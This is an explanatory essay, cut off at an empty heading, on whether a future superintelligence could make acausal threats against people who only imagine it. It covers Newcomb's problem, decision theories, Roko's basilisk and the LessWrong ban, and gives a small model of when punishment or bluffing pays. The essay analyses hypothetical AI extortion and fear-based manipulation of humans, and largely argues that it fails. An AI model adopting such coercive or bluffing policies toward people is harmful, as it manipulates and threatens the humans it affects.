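# Can a future AI make acausal threats against people who only imagine it?

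## What is an acausal threat?

An acausal threat is a threat that would influence its target through mutual prediction alone. Each party acts on a prediction of what the other will do, and the threatener sends no message and has no physical effect on the target. "Acausal extortion" and "acausal blackmail" mean the same thing. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Most people who have heard of it know it through Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did too little to help create it.

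In an ordinary threat, a gang might write to a shopkeeper that it will break her window, which would cost $1,000 to replace, unless she pays $100 by Friday. For the threat to work, she has to receive the letter and know what the gang wants, because without a demand she has nothing to comply with. She also has to expect follow-through, meaning that the gang will break the window if she refuses and leave it alone if she pays. On these figures, paying makes sense for her only if she thinks that refusing raises the chance of a broken window by more than ten percentage points.

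It is harder to explain why the gang would carry out the threat. By Saturday the shopkeeper has either paid or not, and breaking the window can't change that. It also takes an evening and carries some risk of arrest. Gangs do it anyway because they want to collect from other shops and on later Fridays. They make money from their policy, a rule that fixes what they do in each situation ("break the windows of those who don't pay"), and they accept the effort and risk of breaking windows as part of having that policy.

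Without the letter or the gang's reputation, the shopkeeper would have to work out by herself that such a gang exists, what it wants and what it does to people who refuse. The gang would have to adopt its policy because it foresaw that she would work this out. If she would behave the same way whether or not the gang had the policy, the gang gains nothing by having it. People take such threats seriously, despite how hopeless they sound, because of two puzzles in which one agent's choice seems to matter for what another agent does, although neither can affect the other.

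### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle in 1960. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, gives the usual version. A being called Omega, which can predict your actions almost perfectly, offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

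| | Omega predicted "opaque box only" | Omega predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. Someone who holds this view takes both boxes because nothing they do now can change whether the million is in the box, and the second row of the table is better by $1,000 in each column.

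Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. Suppose Omega is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. Taking one box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At 99% accuracy that is $990,000 against $11,000, so the evidential decision theorist takes one box. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever *p* exceeds 50.05%.

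Functional and updateless decision theory also recommend taking one box, but for a different reason. They have an agent choose the output of its decision procedure, or its whole policy, and consider every place where that procedure runs or where somebody predicts it, including Omega's forecast. If your procedure outputs "one box", Omega has predicted this and filled the box. Omega's forecast and your act both depend on the same fact about your procedure, so the reasoning doesn't treat your act as merely a sign of good fortune or require a signal to travel back in time.

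### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In the "one-shot" version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The payoffs here come from the LessWrong wiki article, also called *Roko's basilisk*.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You $10, other $10 | You $0, other $15 |
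| You defect | You $15, other $0 | You $1, other $1 |

Defecting pays more in both columns ($15 against $10, $1 against $0), so a causal decision theorist defects. Two of them playing each other get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating. If the other player is an exact copy of you, only the two cells with matching choices can occur, so you get $10 by cooperating and $1 by defecting. The causal decision theorist still defects, because her choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because her own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A functional or updateless decision theorist cooperates because both players are running the same procedure and she is choosing its output.

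A close copy is a more realistic opponent than an exact one. If it makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, then on the evidential calculation cooperating is worth 10*r* dollars and defecting is worth *r* + 15(1 − *r*) dollars. Cooperating is therefore better only when *r* is above 62.5%, compared with 50.05% in Newcomb's problem. The threshold depends on the payoffs, so a resemblance close enough for one bargain can be too weak for another.

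"Influence without causation" is a slightly misleading label. The choice doesn't cause the prediction, but the correlation between them has an ordinary causal history, because Omega has learned something about you. Likewise, the copy's choice correlates with yours because you both came from the same original. The LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* also notes in passing that there is generally some common cause in the past. These theories do not apply to an agent that shares no such history with you and has no information about you.

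The evidential and updateless views agree so far, but they disagree about a case from *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). God tosses a coin. If it had landed tails, he would have given you $1 million, provided you are the sort of person who would give him $5 on heads. It landed heads, and he asks for the $5. Most people aren't tempted to pay. Causal and evidential decision theorists aren't either, because once you have seen the coin, paying loses you $5 and isn't evidence of anything good. But if you were programming an agent before the toss, you would make it pay, because with a fair coin that policy is worth about $499,997 on average and refusing is worth nothing. Under updateless decision theory, the agent follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand, even after it knows it has lost the toss.

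Carrying out a threat poses the same problem as the coin case. A threatener whose target has already refused is like the agent who has lost the coin toss. Punishing the target uses resources and recovers nothing, and the only argument for doing it is that an agent with that policy does better overall. That argument might persuade an updateless reasoner, but it won't persuade a purely causal one with no reputation to protect.

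### Trade, and how a threat differs from it

Acausal trade is the cooperative counterpart of an acausal threat. *Acausal Trade*, the standard statement of the idea, describes two agents who each work out what the other would want and do it, which leaves both better off. They may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. The idea grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for the reasoning that leads players who can't talk to cooperate because each expects the others to think alike. Gary Drescher extended it to agents who infer what a similar agent will do from facts about their own behaviour. Acausal trade doesn't require the agents to be similar or to want the same things.

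In a toy example, one agent mostly values time and another mostly values space. Neither knows in advance which sort of universe it will be in. If the time-lover ends up with plenty of space and little time, it can do little for itself, but it can use the space to benefit the space-lover, expecting that the space-lover would do the same for it in the opposite situation. On average, both agents get more of what they value this way.

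The trade requires each agent to give some probability to the existence of a suitable partner, and to know that the partner can predict its behaviour very well. *Acausal Trade* lists several ways such prediction might be possible: the agents might know each other's source code, share a similar mental architecture, simulate each other, or reason only from the fact that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal. An agent can't let a good enough predictor commit and then back out, because the predictor would have foreseen this and never committed. If either side predicts badly, the trade fails. The partners also have to be close enough in power for the weaker one to have something worth offering the stronger one.

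In the standard account, the agents may be in separate universes, or one may live in the other's future. The second case applies to a future AI and a person alive today.

An acausal threat works the same way as an acausal trade, except that the target would prefer that the threatener had never considered her, whereas a trader is glad to have a partner who takes her into account. The shopkeeper loses $100 if she pays and $1,000 if the gang breaks her window, but she would have lost nothing if the gang had never thought of her shop. (The comparison is with a world in which nobody aims a punishment at her. She might still have other reasons to want the threatener to exist.) An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise even when that leaves it worse off can presumably bind itself to carry out a threat in the same way, so the ability that makes acausal trade look possible makes acausal threats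 look possible too.

The LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* explains the basic structure with two agents, Alice and Bob, who know each other's source code. Alice lives before Bob. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice can read this in his code before he exists, so his policy can affect her decision without his sending her anything. If Bob is a causal reasoner, the threat fails, because he would see no point in spending resources to influence a choice already in the past, and Alice could read that in his code too. If Bob follows updateless decision theory, or its forerunner timeless decision theory, he can recognise that Alice in effect has a copy of him in her head, so their decisions are correlated.

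The example assumes a lot, since Alice has Bob's actual code and is certain that he will exist. Even then, it doesn't follow that she should pay. Nobody has formally shown that agents who follow these theories would give in to blackmail.

### The 2010 case

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko published a post on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence where anyone with a few points of standing could publish. Roko combined two proposals by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blog's founder, and was troubled by the result. One was timeless decision theory. The other was a goal for a future superintelligence, "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), under which the AI would pursue roughly what humanity would want after further reflection and moral progress. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Stuart Armstrong had already described "acausal blackmail" as an implication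 of timeless decision theory in a post that March.

Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence running on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) after everything had gone right. Such an AI would want to have existed sooner, because people die every day whom it could have saved. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or its whole future) but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. The expectation of punishment would push people to give more. He thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this argument, since they were more likely to be able to simulate it mentally. Popular retellings usually widen the group from potential donors to anyone who has heard of the AI and failed to help build it, but Roko worried most about people who were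 already giving and not giving enough.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, as Rob Bensinger stressed in his 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He wasn't raising money, either. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than donations, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the designers to replace CEV with something that couldn't use negative incentives on the people trying to reduce the risk.

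Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments and deleted the post and its discussion within about four hours. He also banned the topic, partly to avoid giving anyone a reason to carry out such a threat. The ban lasted about five years. By the time Bensinger wrote about the ban in 2015, it had ended, and LessWrong had a wiki page explaining the argument.

Yudkowsky did not believe Roko's argument, though many outsiders took the deletion as proof that he did. He has said that a friendly AI torturing people who failed to help it exist has a probability of about zero, and in 2014 he argued that the threat fails because the AI would have no incentive to carry it out and no human knows enough to be blackmailed this way. By his own later account, he worried that some unknown variant might work, and he thought it wrong to expose readers to that possibility when it had no benefit for them. His words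 at the time mostly fit this account, though they sound more worried. In his deletion notice, he described the issues in the post as "hopefully" untrue and said that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He seems to have rejected the scenario but remained nervous about similar ones. He later called the removal "a huge mistake", and it made the argument famous.

It is harder to tell how many LessWrong readers accepted the argument, because the original thread was deleted along with the post. Bensinger reports that commenters promptly rejected Roko's basic points. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some complained that merely reading the post had put them in danger, and Roko himself mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had terrible nightmares about the idea. The best numbers come from the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016),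 which covers 3,083 respondents from LessWrong's wider readership. Of the 1,469 who answered a question on whether Roko's argument is correct, 72% said no, 5% said yes, and 23% said yes but thought that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Eight of the 75 people who gave a plain yes had also said that they didn't know what the argument was. The respondents were volunteers answering six years after the post, so the survey can't show what readers thought in July 2010, but it is some evidence against the claim that the idea gripped the community. Even *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later post on the site that defends the threat, begins by acknowledging an apparent consensus that acausal extortion doesn't work on people.

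A consensus can be right for bad reasons, though. Alice had Bob's source code, but nobody alive today has the source code of a future superintelligence. Can a person living today and an AI that does not yet exist predict each other well enough for the AI's actual policy, and not just the person's idea of it, to affect what the person does?

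## Which links can run between a person today and an AI in the future?

Debates about acausal threats often concern whether a "bidirectional causal link" joins the threatener and the target, but the phrase can mean different things. Literally, it means that each party physically affects the other, as when a gang sends a shopkeeper a threatening letter and the shopkeeper sends back money. A person today and a future AI have no such link, because the person's actions can affect the AI but the AI can't affect actions taken before it existed.

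The phrase can also mean that each party simulates the other in enough detail to work out what the other would do. No signal has to pass between them. If your model of the AI is accurate, your conclusions about it depend on what the AI is really like.

In the loosest sense, a link is a correlation between two decision procedures. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this a logical connection, as opposed to a causal one. Two copies of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other are connected in this way. Soares and Fallenstein argue that such connections arise readily whenever someone has information, even imperfect information, about how an agent decides, and acts on a prediction of what it will do. In one of their examples, an AI plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

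An acausal threat needs this correlation. It can come from simulation or from similarity, as in Gary Drescher's version of acausal cooperation. But similarity is little use to the target of a threat. Two similar prisoners face the same choice, so each can infer the other's decision from their own. A person deciding whether to hand over money and an AI deciding whether to punish people face different choices. Knowing that you are inclined to refuse tells you very little about whether an AI would punish refusal.

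Correlations can also mislead. In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, an AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends the AI a letter only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The letter explains this and asks for $100 million. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An AI that pays such letters loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that ignores them loses about $0.6 million. A person who treats their own refusal as a sign that a vengeful AI is coming would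 be making a similar mistake.

### A graph of the threat

In a causal graph, an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to cause the second. A graph of a future AI's threat needs four nodes: the AI's real policy, the person's idea of that policy, the person's act, and what the AI later knows. One arrow runs from the person's idea to the act, because people act on what they believe. Another runs from the act to what the AI later knows, through evidence such as bank records and emails. The AI's policy and its knowledge together determine whom it punishes. A weaker arrow runs from the act to the AI's policy, since what people do today influences which AIs they build.

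The AI's real policy can't causally affect the person's idea of it, because the policy comes later. The idea can still match the policy if both have a common cause. In the example of Alice and Bob, Alice could read Bob's program before Bob existed, so her idea of him and his later behaviour both came from the program.

A person's idea of the AI can also match the AI's policy because the idea helped bring that policy about. Suppose an engineer is so afraid that somebody else will build a punishing AI that he builds one first, so that it won't punish him. He knows its policy because he wrote it. This involves no acausal reasoning, because the engineer is responding to other people who might build such an AI, and anyone who fears his AI is responding to him.

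A simple test for backward dependence is to ask whether the person would have acted differently if the AI's real policy had been different. If Bob's program had been different, Alice would have read different code. But if a superintelligence built in 2040 turns out to have no interest in punishing anyone, a person who read about Roko's basilisk in 2026 will still have read the same article.

### What a later AI could know about a person

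The forward link is much easier to establish. An AI that wants to know who gave money to research on existential risk can look up the donations, so it doesn't need to simulate the donors. But records only cover what people did. To judge whether a policy of punishment was worth having, the AI would also need to know what people would have done if its policy had been different, and for that it needs a model of those people.

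Current AI systems give some idea of how good such a model could be. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an automated voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played five economic games for real money, including a Prisoner's Dilemma. For each person, the researchers gave a language model some of this material, withheld the answer they wanted to predict, and told the model to imitate that person. Participants repeated the tests two weeks later, because people's own answers change and a simulation can hardly be expected to predict them more accurately than their earlier answers do. The figures below come from a revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model. The attitude questions come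 from the long-running American General Social Survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Attitude questions matched | Average error in the games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, or its average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

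On attitudes, the richest simulations closed almost two-thirds of the gap between guesses based on demographics and how consistently people repeated their own answers. When the researchers deleted 80% of each interview transcript, the accuracy of the interview simulations fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An AI might therefore simulate someone fairly well from an incomplete record, such as their old emails.

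The simulations were much worse at predicting people's choices in games than their attitudes. Knowing more about a person didn't help the model predict what they would do with real money, and no simulation was reliably better than guessing the average choice. The poor result on games seems more relevant here than the good one on attitudes, because a person in a game, like a person under threat, has to decide whether to give up money when the outcome may depend on someone else.

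Other researchers have built "digital twins", which are models that use one person's past answers to predict their answers to new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building them that covers 2,058 Americans. Its twins were about 72% accurate on questions held back from them, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. In a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

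The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%, but the same model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts. Random answers scored 62.9%, because near misses get partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, that counts as 83% accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged about 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for the demographic version, so the twins had picked up a little that was individual to each person.

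The simulations in Park's revised paper seem to capture individuals better than that. The richest ones agreed with the real person on 73% of attitude questions and with a generic simulation on 64%, while simulations built from demographics agreed more with the generic simulation than with the real person. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from a better model, because the questions and the material about each person also differed. Peng and colleagues report that the simulations in the original 2024 version, which used interviews, matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own when asked again. For the interview simulations in the revised version, that figure works out at about 87%. If the two versions scored comparable questions, two years of better models have raised it very little.

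Predicting a person's answer is also different from predicting how that answer would change. The nearest evidence comes from five experiments in which Park and colleagues compared a treatment's effect on real participants with its effect on simulations of them. Treatments with larger effects on the participants also tended to have larger effects on the simulations (the correlation was 0.92, though with only five experiments), but the richest simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. An AI that made the same mistake about threats would expect them to affect people several times more than they do.

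A future AI may predict people far better than this. It also wouldn't need to predict every individual correctly, since it could judge a policy by its average effect on a large group. But better prediction can't create backward dependence, where people's conduct varies with the AI's real policy. If their conduct doesn't vary with that policy, a perfect predictor will find that it doesn't.

### The apple and the donation

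Participants in a 2026 LessWrong discussion considered the backward direction using trades, a friendlier case than threats. According to the essay that started it, acausal trades are ordinary bets on indirect information. Suppose you study history and find evidence of an old civilisation that cared a great deal about having apples in particular places and would pay for them with donations to charity. You know of nothing that destroyed it, so you conclude that its descendants probably still exist and would send $50 to your favourite charity if you left an apple in the right spot. You will never see the donation, but an apple is cheap, so you leave one.

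One reader accepted this reasoning but pointed out that it still involves some causation. The descendants will check the spot and donate if they find an apple, so leaving the apple causes the donation, even if you never hear about it. The reader was more sceptical of trades that are acausal "in both directions", where nobody checks and the other side decides whether to donate based on a guess about you. If you hold their guess fixed, the donation is the same whether or not you leave the apple. Leaving it only makes sense if their guess somehow depends on what you really do.

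Another reader thought even this was too generous. If you have no evidence about the other side, you have to consider an enormous number of possible civilisations, and some of them would want that spot kept clear of apples.

The essay's answer to such doubts was that a correlation is enough. You can trade with them if they donate when you leave the apple and not otherwise, whatever you call the relationship. That seems right, but something has to produce the correlation. In the apple story, two physical links produce it. The historical evidence carries information from the old civilisation to you, and the apple carries information about you to that civilisation's descendants.

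The link between you and a future AI runs in only one direction. The AI can check records of what you did, but it has left no evidence for you to examine. Everything you believe about its policy comes from other people's speculation and from general reasoning about what such an AI would want.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, also from 2026, tries to derive the missing link from general reasoning. In its scenario, people and an AI both ask whether the AI would benefit from torturing those who chose not to contribute to its creation. To answer, each has to imagine the other, and a "yes" would validate itself. The post considers "yes" likely because the idea deeply disturbs so many people. Their fear is good evidence for the link from people's idea of the policy to their acts. But they would be just as disturbed if the AI that eventually exists had no such policy, so their fear doesn't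 link their idea to the AI's actual policy. The post also concedes that "no" might validate itself in the same way and that choosing between the answers takes further analysis. People would have to do that analysis well enough for their answer to match the AI's, whichever it is.

### Why would an AI punish anyone for the past?

Even with backward dependence, the AI would need a reason to carry out its threat once the past is settled. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle in his 2014 statement on Roko's basilisk, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints.

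The graph shows why a causal reasoner would find no reason to carry out the punishment. Soares and Fallenstein describe causal decision theory as evaluating an act by cutting the arrows that lead into it and following the arrows that lead out. The punishment would make a person suffer and use some of the AI's resources, but no arrow leads from it back to what the person did decades earlier. Yudkowsky added that this obstacle holds only to the extent that causal decision theory does. Most arguments against mutual defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma are implicitly arguments against that theory too.

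Evidential decision theory doesn't help the AI much, because the AI learns through the forward link what people did. Once it knows who refused, punishing them isn't evidence of a better outcome, just as paying God $5 isn't evidence of one after the coin has landed heads. An evidential AI might avoid this problem by committing to a policy before it read the records, when it could still treat its commitment as evidence that people had foreseen it and complied. But until then it would have to remain ignorant of a good deal of history, including how people reacted to Roko's basilisk, and an AI that had learned from the internet would probably know much of that from the start.

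An updateless reasoner can know all this and still ask which policy would have been best to have from the beginning. For such an AI, the case looks like Newcomb's problem with the AI choosing the boxes and the person playing Omega. The person made a guess about the AI long ago and acted on it. If the guess tracked the AI's real policy, punishing is like taking one box: it costs something now, but agents that do it tend to find a better past behind them. (Whether the gain covers the cost is a separate calculation.)

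One argument that an AI wouldn't reason this way starts from an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite itself. Such an AI can foresee that it will do badly in future Newcomb problems, so it has an ordinary causal reason to change. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the agent it would become. This new agent takes one box if Omega examines it before filling the boxes, but takes both if Omega examined the old agent and worked out what successor it would write. It acts as though its choices control whatever is correlated with them, but only where those things are causally downstream of its own creation. Any agents it builds will have the same cut-off.

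A causal reasoner has a reason to put the cut-off at the moment it rewrites itself, even though that looks arbitrary. Suppose the AI rewrites itself at 7:00 and Omega filled the boxes at 6:59. The AI regards their contents as already settled, so in its view a successor that takes only one box would give up $1,000 for nothing. It does better to write a successor that makes an exception for predictions made before 7:00.

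The same reasoning applies to threats. The AI might well build a successor that punishes people who defy it from then on, because those people can learn of the policy and respond to it. It would not have the successor punish people who defied it before it existed, because that would use resources and cause nothing useful. Roko's potential donors are all in this earlier group. Some people alive today may live until such an AI exists, and it could then threaten them in the ordinary way, but that wouldn't be an acausal threat.

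dxu, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, regards the cut-off as a serious flaw, because it means that a causal agent can never fully repair itself. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem shows the flaw from the target's side, where a causal agent that is free to rewrite itself still gives in to some kinds of blackmail. For people who live before the AI, it is a convenient flaw.

However, the AI might never have been a causal reasoner. It could pick up updateless reasoning from its designers or its training before it was able to redesign itself, and it would then have no reason to add the exception. It also wouldn't obviously lose out to AIs that have the exception. In debates about this, LessWrong users have pointed out that learning about a decision theory is not the same as adopting it. An AI of this kind is possible and might keep reasoning this way, but something has to make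 it reason this way in the first place.

I think both sides are right that a causal reasoner wouldn't become a threat to people in its past just by getting smarter, and that nobody can promise every future AI will start out as a causal reasoner. But an updateless AI would still need the backward dependence to threaten those people. Updateless reasoning gives it a reason to use that dependence where it exists, but can't create it.

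## Why might a person who cannot model the AI be immune?

The usual argument that people can't supply this dependence is that nobody alive today can model a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in his 2014 statement. He first says that the AI has no causal reason to punish anyone for the past, then describes this second obstacle, which would remain even if the AI followed some other decision theory.

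### Why the AI would rather bluff

Yudkowsky, quoted in the LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk*, compares the threat to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. You do best in that game if the other player cooperates because she believes you will cooperate if and only if she does, and you then defect. With the wiki's payoffs, you would get $15 instead of $10. She knows this too, so before cooperating she needs a strong reason to think you won't defect.

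In the basilisk case, the AI "defects" by not punishing anyone. It benefits when people believe it will punish them, because that belief makes some of them help, but the punishment itself only uses up resources. The AI therefore does best if people believe the threat and it never punishes anyone.

"Bluffing" is a slightly odd word for this, since the AI doesn't have to do anything. People frighten themselves by reading about it decades before it exists. A gang that extorts shopkeepers has to break the windows of those who refuse to pay, because other shopkeepers would notice if it didn't. The AI has no such reason to carry out its threat, because nobody in 2026 can check what it does in 2040.

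The AI has a reason to punish a person for not helping only if she can tell whether it would carry out its threat. If she can tell, she won't help an AI that is bluffing, so it must be willing to punish to get her help. A person who cannot model the AI can't tell, so she gives the same help whether or not it would punish her, and the AI saves resources by not punishing.

In the wiki's example, Alice has read Bob's source code, so if his program skipped the punishment, she would see that and keep her money. Yudkowsky thinks that no human is in Alice's position. As far as he can see, "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knows enough to give a future AI a reason to blackmail them, even if they tried.

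He adds that nobody would have a good reason to try. Two AIs that know a great deal about each other and badly want to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma might convince each other that neither will cheat, and both would be glad they did. But the target of a threat would only expose herself to real threats by learning to tell them from bluffs.

Yudkowsky had relied on the same idea in his angry reply to Roko in 2010. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in "sufficient detail" to give them a motive, but doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough detail to do it. He wasn't sure that he did either. In 2014 he mentioned further obstacles that he wouldn't describe, in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described. The undisclosed obstacles may be good ones, but nobody else can assess them, so the case for immunity has to rest on what he published.

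Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, restated the argument in 2023 in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. About once a month, a new user would arrive on the site frightened of Roko's basilisk or something like it. Raemon answered that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI requires simulating it in high resolution, which would take an enormous brain, probably at least the size of a planet. Vaguely imagining some future AI "does not count". Raemon also thought that anyone with such a brain would probably know how to find trading partners that don't extort people.

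Neither of them says how much knowledge would be enough. A planet-sized brain is surely more than the minimum, since one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worthwhile even if Omega is right only slightly more than half the time.

### How accurate would a person's guess have to be?

A small model helps here. Its numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a person's help is worth *B* to the AI, and punishing someone who didn't help costs it *C*. The AI can have a policy of punishing people who don't help, or no such policy. Follow-through pays only if

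*B* × [Pr(help | punishing policy) − Pr(help | no such policy)] > *C* × Pr(no help | punishing policy)

Here Pr(help | punishing policy) is the probability that the person helps if the AI actually has the policy. The left side is the value of the extra help the policy produces. The right side is the AI's expected loss from punishing the person if she refuses.

Suppose a person who can only imagine the AI reads a frightening article that gives her a 30% chance of helping it. The AI's real policy had no influence on the article, so her chance of helping is 30% whether or not the AI would punish her, and the left side of the inequality is zero. If *B* is 100 and *C* is 1, a punishing AI gets 30 − 0.7 = 29.3 on average, and a bluffing AI gets 30.

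Making her more afraid doesn't change which AI does better. If the article gives her a 90% chance of helping, the punishing AI gets 89.9 and the bluffing AI gets 90. Her fear is worth a lot to both of them, but bluffing wins at any positive *C*. (If she were completely certain to help, the two would tie, because there would never be anyone to punish.)

Now suppose she has some real ability to guess the AI's policy. She guesses correctly with probability *q*, whichever policy the AI has, and helps when she guesses "punish". If the AI does punish, she helps with probability *q*. If it doesn't, she helps only by mistake, with probability 1 − *q*. The inequality becomes

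*B*(2*q* − 1) > *C*(1 − *q*)

and rearranging it gives

*q* > (*B* + *C*) / (2*B* + *C*)

When *B* and *C* are equal, she has to guess right more than two-thirds of the time before the AI has a reason to punish. Suppose both are 100. If her guesses are 60% accurate, a punishing AI gets 60 − 40 = 20 and a bluffing AI gets 40, so the AI bluffs. At 70% accuracy, the punishing AI gets 70 − 30 = 40 and the bluffing AI gets 30.

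The threshold falls quickly as punishment takes fewer resources. The last column below shows how much the AI's real policy must raise the person's chance of helping.

| Value of help compared with cost of punishment | Accuracy needed | Increase in the chance of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 66.7% | 33.3 percentage points |
| 10 times | 52.4% | 4.8 percentage points |
| 100 times | 50.25% | 0.5 percentage points |
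| 1,000 times | 50.025% | 0.05 percentage points |

The last row is close to Newcomb's problem, where the million dollars is also 1,000 times the $1,000 in the other box. The threshold in Newcomb's problem is 50.05%, about twice as far above 50% as the threshold in the last row, because a person who takes one box always gives up the $1,000, while the AI uses resources on punishment only when somebody refuses.

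Starting from a coin toss favors the AI, because it means about half of all people help. Suppose instead that only 1% would help an AI with no policy of punishment. If the AI gains 100 times as much from one person's help as it loses by punishing one person, the real policy has to raise the share who help to 1.98% to break even. That is nearly double, because the AI now has to punish almost everyone. If the AI gains 10,000 times as much, it needs only about one extra helper in every 10,000 people.

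It is hard to say which row of the table is realistic. A superintelligence might need very few resources to punish someone. But it might also gain very little by threatening most people, since they can do almost nothing to affect whether or when such an AI exists.

### Does it help to know very little about the AI?

The table shows why knowing little about a superintelligence isn't enough to make a person immune. If punishing her takes few enough of the AI's resources, she could be wrong about nearly everything and still be a worthwhile target, provided that her conduct varied slightly with the AI's real policy.

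For example, suppose a perfectly reliable messenger knows whether a future AI will punish people and tells you only "yes" or "no". You would be as exposed as Alice, even though you would learn nothing about how the AI thinks, how it was built or what else it wants. Someone else could invent a detailed description of an AI, including its reasons for punishing people, and remain completely safe, because the AI that eventually exists had no effect on what she wrote.

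On the model, imagining an AI in more detail makes a person a better target only if it makes their guess about the AI more accurate. Yudkowsky's warning about "sufficient detail" and Raemon's about high resolution can easily suggest that detail alone is enough. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* had been thinking about these threats for roughly ten months, and was most anxious about having done so in too much detail. The commenter described imagining an AI, an alien or a human and considering some of their characteristics in a general way. This produces no evidence about the real AI, so on the model it doesn't make anyone a better target.

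Another commenter asked why the AI would need a target with strong knowledge, since it might decide that torture is worth the resources if it makes people even slightly more likely to cooperate. A slight increase would be enough if punishment took few resources. But the increase has to come from the AI's actual willingness to torture people, and the commenter doesn't explain how that willingness could affect someone who lived before the AI did. Believing that the AI might torture them can affect people, but an AI that was bluffing would benefit from that belief too.

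People's sensitivity to the AI's real policy may be very small, but exactly zero seems too strong. People can observe today's AI systems, and some of what they observe may also shape later ones. If current systems proved vindictive in tests, people would become more afraid of a vindictive superintelligence, and such a superintelligence might also become more likely. Their fear and the AI's later policy would then have a common cause. Developers might know more than the public.

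However, people must also respond in a way that helps the AI. Someone who found good evidence that a future AI would torture people might well try harder to stop anyone from building it. Roko reacted to his own argument this way. If better evidence of a punishing AI makes people less likely to help it, the left side of the inequality is negative and punishment is a waste, however few resources it takes. With thresholds this close to 50%, a small tendency to resist would be enough to outweigh a small tendency to give in.

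The AI might also be unsure how sensitive people were to its policy. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that people could guess its policy with 60% accuracy, and a 99% chance that they were guessing at random, with 50% accuracy. Their average accuracy is then 50.1%. The AI would still bluff if it valued their help at 100 times what it would give up to punish them, but at 1,000 times it would punish. An AI could therefore punish people who had no ability to predict what it would do, because it wrongly suspected that they had some.

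An AI with a good historical record seems unlikely to mistake people's guesses about it for knowledge of its policy. It could see that the people of 2026 had read some blog posts and had no access to its code, without reconstructing anyone's private thoughts. It could also work out what evidence about its policy existed at the time and how people reacted to it. A superintelligence that predicts people well enough to be dangerous in this way should also be good at noticing that they were guessing.

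Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives people good reason to think they are safe, but doesn't prove it. Raemon tells anxious readers that they can't hurt themselves by thinking about the basilisk. That is probably true, but "can't" is slightly stronger than the argument supports. The argument works only if people's helpful response to the AI's real policy is smaller than a threshold that nobody can calculate, and that threshold could be very low.

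### The chess-engine objection

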